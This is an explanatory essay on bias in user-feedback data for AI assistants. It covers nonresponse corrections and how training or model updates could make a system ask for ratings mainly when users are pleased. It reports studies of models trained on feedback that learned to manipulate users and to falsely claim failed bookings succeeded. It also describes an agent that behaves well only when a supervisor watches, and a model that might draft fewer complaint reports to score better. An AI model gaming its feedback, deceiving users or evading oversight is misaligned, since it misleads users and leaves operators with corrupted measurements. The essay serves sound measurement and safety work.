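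Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, ran this test in Norway. In April 2020, the national statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to a survey about work during the first pandemic lockdown. Each person who completed it had a chance of between 0% and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% with no incentive and about 51.6% with the two highest incentives. Among participants, 7.5% of those offered no incentive had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered high incentives.

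Government records covered everyone invited, so the researchers could compare participants with the whole population. Before the lockdown, participants who were offered no incentive had earned 18% more than the population average. High incentives increased participation but widened this gap to 30%. Reweighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling often failed to help, and in the high-incentive group it raised the error in the estimated rate of job loss from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

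Dutz and colleagues trace part of the problem to two kinds of nonparticipant: people who saw the invitation but declined because the incentive was too low, and people who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so incentives and reminders changed the sample in opposite ways. This is a good reason to log whether a user saw a request, and to avoid corrections that rank everyone on a single scale of reluctance.

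An AI operator could encourage some users to respond by offering a small credit or showing a more prominent pop-up. Suppose 82% of users are satisfied, and the encouragement raises the response rate from 10% to 15% among them and from 20% to 22% among dissatisfied users. Measured satisfaction would then be 69.5% without the encouragement and 75.6% with it. With 1,000 requests in each group, that six-point gap could easily be due to chance, and a reliable test would need about 12,000 requests in all.

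The test can also miss bias. Doubling both response rates leaves measured satisfaction at 69.5%, as in the earlier table, so the test would not detect the bias. A match between the groups is therefore only weak evidence that the data are unbiased, although a difference is strong evidence of bias.

### Following up people who did not answer

The most dependable remedy is to find out what the users who didn't answer thought. In the random-asking example, 236 of 2,000 users answered. Without any assumption about the other 1,764, true satisfaction among the people asked could be anywhere from 8% (if none of the 1,764 was satisfied) to 96% (if all were). From participants alone, the Norwegian researchers could likewise conclude only that between 30% and 83% of the population had been employed before the lockdown. The true figure was 57%.

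Operators can narrow this by considering what would overturn a particular conclusion. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) proposes calculating how many nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to reverse a statistical result, and tries the method on a customer satisfaction survey. A similar calculation here shows that most of the 2,000 users were satisfied unless fewer than about 47% of the silent ones were. For overall satisfaction to exceed 80%, at least 81.4% of the silent users would have to be satisfied, and the 236 answers give no reason to believe that.

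In the invented example, 1,476 of the 1,764 silent users (83.7%) were satisfied. Adding the 164 satisfied users who answered gives 1,640 out of 2,000, or 82%, the true satisfaction rate.

The operator doesn't have to reach all of them. A random 200 would be enough for a useful estimate, if they all answered:

0.118 × 69.5% + 0.882 × 83.7% = 82%

The first term covers the 11.8% of users who answered the original request, and the second covers everyone else. The result would now be centred on the right figure, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points, compared with six for the original answers.

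The main difficulty is getting 200 silent users to answer, which may take a personal message, a payment or a phone call. If half of the satisfied users and 70% of the dissatisfied users in the follow-up replied, 78.6% of the replies would come from satisfied users and the combined estimate would be 77.5%, which removes well over half of the original error. A weak follow-up removes less of the error. The election survey that Li and colleagues analysed was a follow-up intended to study nonresponse, but with a response rate of 48.3% it still put turnout above 85%.

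Operators could instead ask trained reviewers to judge a random sample of the unanswered conversations, where privacy rules allow it. Reviewers don't stop replying when they are annoyed, but they can judge only the quality of the answer, not whether the user was satisfied.

Engineers can also use a follow-up to correct preference data. In the earlier example, users who preferred long answers were twice as likely to reply as those who preferred short ones. If engineers learned this ratio from the follow-up, and it was the same for every pair of long and short answers, they could subtract 0.69 points from the reward model's score for every long answer. If the ratio varied by topic, they would need enough follow-up responses on each topic to estimate it separately.

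## Can a system come to ask mainly when the answer will be favourable?

This can happen in two ways. First, a model update may unintentionally shift feedback requests towards satisfied users. This requires only an ordinary update and a feedback trigger that depends on the model. Second, if the system can influence the decision to ask, training may reward it for asking when the user is likely to be pleased. Published evidence for this comes from a simple simulation.

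### When an update changes whom the system asks

Suppose the invented assistant sends 2,000 requests a week, mostly in conversations where the model is uncertain, and everyone replies. An update then makes the model more confident in hard conversations, although its answers are no better. Fewer hard conversations now trigger a request, so more of the 2,000 requests go to routine conversations.

| | Before the update | After the update |
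|---|---:|---:|
| Asking probability in hard conversations | 8% | 5% |
| Asking probability in routine conversations | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Hard share of requests | 80% | 50% |
| Measured satisfaction | 58% | 70% |
| True satisfaction | 82% | 82% |

The 70% is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90%. With the response rates used earlier (10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied ones), the measured figure would rise from 41% to 54%, so the false improvement would be about as large.

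If the system logged the new asking probabilities, inverse-probability weighting would give 82% both before and after the update. Sorting the answers into hard and routine would also work here, but it would fail if the update changed which hard conversations trigger a request. Suppose the model becomes confident about 4,000 of the 10,000 hard answers that dissatisfy users, and the system stops asking about them. Measured satisfaction in hard conversations would then be 10,000 out of 16,000, or 62.5%, and the combined estimate would be 84.5%. Weighting can't correct for the missing 4,000 either, unless the system still asks about such answers at some minimum rate.

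To detect this drift, the operator could send 500 requests a week at random, under a rule that no model update can change. If everyone replied, about 82% of these ratings would be favourable both before and after the update, with a margin of error of about five points on the change. A 12-point rise in the other ratings would then have to come from a change in whom the system asks.

At the lower response rates, 500 requests bring only about 59 answers. The operator would need roughly eight weeks of data on each side of the update to reduce the margin to six points. The random sample would also show 69.5% instead of 82%, but that error cancels out of the comparison as long as response rates stay the same. The operator can check more quickly without any answers, because the log shows that the hard share of requests has fallen.

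The operator could also keep the old model just to compute the trigger. That makes successive weeks more comparable, but the old model's uncertainty gradually becomes a worse guide to where the new one fails.

Engineers can cause the same shift when they choose between triggers. Suppose a team tests one rule that triggers feedback requests after routine conversations and another that triggers them after hard ones, and keeps the rule with the higher average rating. The first rule averages 90% and the second 50%, so the team keeps the first and may believe it has found a better moment to ask. No operator appears to have published a measurement of either kind of drift, so its size in real products is unknown.

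### When asking can earn a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by rewarding some of its actions more than others. Suppose the decision to ask for feedback is one of those actions. A satisfied answer earns 1, a dissatisfied one earns −1, and each request costs *c* because it interrupts the user. A conversation without a request earns 0. If the user is satisfied with probability *q* and always answers, the expected reward for asking is

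q − (1 − q) − c = 2q − 1 − c

Asking therefore brings a net gain on average when *q* is above (1 + *c*) / 2. If *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 60%. The invented assistant would gain 0.6 on average by asking in a routine conversation and lose 0.2 by asking in a hard one. Training would push it towards asking only in routine conversations, where measured satisfaction is 90%. This would happen even though every user answered honestly and no engineer had written a rule to avoid unhappy users.

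The problem comes from the value, *v*, that training gives to silence. The gain from asking then becomes 2q − 1 − c − v.

| Value of a conversation without a request | Gain from asking, routine | Gain from asking, hard | What training favours |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Asking only in routine conversations |
| −1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Asking everywhere |
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Never asking |
| Best estimate (0.8 routine, 0 hard) | −0.2 | −0.2 | Never asking, unless the answer is useful |

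Only the option in the last row removes the link between asking and expected satisfaction. The operator then has to give the system another reason to ask, such as the value of the information.

The estimates also have to be right. If the system's estimate for silence in hard conversations is 0.6 when the true value is 0, asking there lowers its reward by 0.8. Training would steer it away from asking in the conversations it overrates, so new answers would never correct the overestimate. This remedy therefore still requires some random requests.

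### Agents that pay to see their rewards

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that earns a reward for every action but sees it only if it pays a fixed cost. The aim is to maximise

total reward, seen or unseen − c × number of requests

Because unseen rewards count in full, asking never raises this total directly. It pays only if the answer improves later choices.

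Krueger and colleagues argue that when an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards don't change, its best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a question knows no more in the next round and has less time left to use an answer, so asking is worth less than before. This reasoning fails for a deployed assistant, because its users, tasks and model all change. An operator that stopped asking would not notice if satisfaction fell.

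Deciding when to stop asking is also hard. One more answer rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values questions one at a time stops too early. Krueger and colleagues propose comparing the total penalty for asking enough questions to reverse the current choice with the expected loss from settling on that choice now. If reversing it would take 20 answers at a penalty of 2 each, the total of 40 is less than an expected loss of 100, so the agent should keep asking. In their tests this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked better across different penalties.

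*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) develops a more general model. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, each action affects both the reward and the situation the agent faces next. The monitored version adds a separate process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. A request to see the reward can fail, as a request for feedback does when a user ignores it.

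Their example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is as bad as it would be if the owner were watching, so the robot should not treat missing feedback as indifference or learn to avoid being seen. In this model, the monitor affects only what the agent observes, not the true reward.

#### A robot that asks when it waters

The closest published evidence for the second route comes from a simulated plant-watering robot in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026). The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 point for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 points for spilling water on the floor. At each step it could give up 0.2 points to see its reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three ways of handling the rewards it didn't see.

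| Treatment of unseen rewards in training | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Discard those steps | To ask only when watering plants |
| Count them as 0 | To ask all the time |
| Fill them in with a learned estimate | To stop asking, and to water almost optimally |

The paper's first result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the robot asks for feedback when it will be favourable. Watering a dry plant is the only action that earns points, but the paper doesn't separate watering that the robot could expect to go well from watering that it could expect to go badly.

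The second result doesn't fit the decision model above. With silence worth 0, the model predicts that the robot would ask to see its reward only when it expected more than 0.2, yet it also asked on moves that earned nothing. This may be because the model treats each choice separately, while the robot learned the value of whole sequences of actions. Both results show that careless treatment of silence can distort when a system asks, but the model doesn't reliably predict how.

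The learned estimate worked well in this test, and also when the robot could see rewards in only half of a room. It failed when the researchers put cacti, which should not be watered, in the unmonitored half. The robot had never seen the penalty for watering a cactus, and it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then trained 500 reward models and chose actions that did well even under the more pessimistic ones. With this method, the robot watered some unfamiliar plants about a fifth as often as before, and familiar plants slightly more often. An assistant that estimates satisfaction in conversations it never asks about could make the same mistake, and similar caution might limit the damage.

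#### Assuming the best or the worst

Many exploration methods assume that an untried action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when an agent is penalised for observing rewards. In its example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one further away, and it can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent values both coins equally highly, so it skips the button, takes the nearer coin and never sees the reward that would correct its estimate.

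Their remedy separates exploring from earning rewards. The agent picks the action it has tried least often and goes to try it whenever log(*t*) / *N* is above a threshold, where *t* is the number of steps taken and *N* is the number of times it has tried that action. After 10,000 steps, with a threshold of 1, it would explore an action tried five times (a ratio of 1.8) but not one tried 20 times (0.46). The decision depends only on these counts, so a low expected reward doesn't stop the agent from exploring.

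*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that assumes the worst about rewards the agent has never seen. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to an outcome the agent can never observe. After enough attempts, the agent avoids the third path, even though it might lead to treasure. Pessimism alone would also make the agent avoid actions whose rewards are merely hard to see, so the algorithm first makes it look for every reward it can observe. The method learned faster than the one in *Beyond Optimism* on about four dozen test problems.

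Kazemipour and colleagues assume the worst case only where no reward has ever been observed. For user feedback, that would mean kinds of conversation that nobody has rated. Giving every unrated conversation a value of −1 would instead encourage constant requests.

### Keeping the choice of moment out of training

An operator can avoid the problem of valuing silence by letting separate software decide when to ask, and never training that decision on the ratings. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents simple tests for AI agents, makes a similar suggestion. In one test, stepping on a certain tile always lowers the agent's true score, but the agent sees the punishment only when a supervisor is present, and it knows when that is. One remedy the paper suggests is random inspections, which give the agent a constant incentive to behave as if the supervisor were present.

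Even when separate software decides when to ask for feedback, the model can skew the timing if it can influence what triggers the request. Suppose the software asks whenever a conversation ends, and training rewards good ratings. The model could earn more reward by ending conversations when users seem pleased and prolonging them when users seem annoyed. Deciding at random, for each question, whether to ask for a rating has a similar weakness, because the model can influence how many questions a conversation contains.

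It is safer for the software to select conversations at random before the assistant replies, and to fix in advance when the feedback request will appear. The assistant should not be able to tell which conversations were selected. Even then, it may affect which users leave before the request appears.

### Shaping the answer and choosing the moment

Training on user feedback can also teach a model to write what pleases the people who rate it. There is much more evidence for this than for a model choosing when to ask.

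For most experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They chose four settings in which they expected harmful behaviour, including emotional support and travel booking. Over repeated rounds of training, the model learned to encourage harmful plans when users rewarded this, and to say that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users in the support setting rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the rest.

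Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful examples, the booking assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the changes.

The researchers deliberately made the simulated feedback easy to exploit, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can produce under such conditions, but not how common such results would be among real users. Evidence from real products has come since then. Thumbs ratings may have contributed to flattery in the GPT-4o update, and the link to training was clearer in Meta's experiment with hearts.

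In the simulations, the researchers chose which conversations received ratings, and the model could not request one. The booking assistant came closest to choosing the moment, because it sometimes carried on as if nothing had failed and asked for more details, which kept the user from learning about the error before giving a rating. Meta's model, which learned to say goodbye, is also a borderline case, because people tended to add hearts after that kind of message, although they did so without being asked.

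Choosing when to ask may require planning further ahead than these experiments allowed. An assistant that waits for a user's mood to improve gives up an immediate rating for a better one several messages later. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training over one or two. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger method would teach a model to time its requests. No published study appears to show a deployed language model learning to do so.

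### Review requests and reports drafted by Claude

Businesses can choose favourable moments on purpose. Some hotels reportedly asked for reviews only from guests they expected to be positive. Each review may be honest, but a reader who takes the average as typical of all guests will be misled.

The invented assistant's dissatisfaction detector could serve the same purpose. If the operator asked only in conversations the detector did not flag and everyone replied, measured satisfaction would be 93% (73,800 of 79,200 users), compared with 39% in flagged conversations. A hotel has a reason to prefer the higher figure because good reviews attract customers. An AI company that advertises its ratings would have a similar reason, while a team looking for bugs would want to ask in the flagged conversations instead.

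A 2026 feature of Claude Code gives the model some control over when users are asked for feedback. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can draft a feedback report when a tool keeps failing, when it can't help with a request, when it notices a mistake or the user points one out, or when the user asks for a report. The draft stays on the user's computer until the user sends it. Users can edit the text first and decide whether to attach the conversation.

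Most of these triggers concern failures, so the feature is designed to collect unfavourable feedback. But Anthropic receives a report only if Claude drafts it and the user sends it. A mistake that neither of them notices produces no draft. If an update made Claude worse at noticing its own mistakes, Anthropic could receive fewer reports even though the product had not improved.

Limits on interruptions affect the sample too. By default, users see at most three of these drafts as pop-up cards in a session, and later ones only add to a count at the bottom of the screen. The queue holds ten drafts, and an eleventh replaces the oldest, so someone who has many problems and rarely checks the queue will lose some reports. Organisations with zero data retention can't send any reports.

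Anthropic's description of the feature mentions no reward or penalty for drafting a report. If an operator trained a model to receive fewer complaints and counted these reports as complaints, the model could score better by drafting fewer of them. The user's right to review each draft would not prevent this, because users can't review reports the model never drafted.
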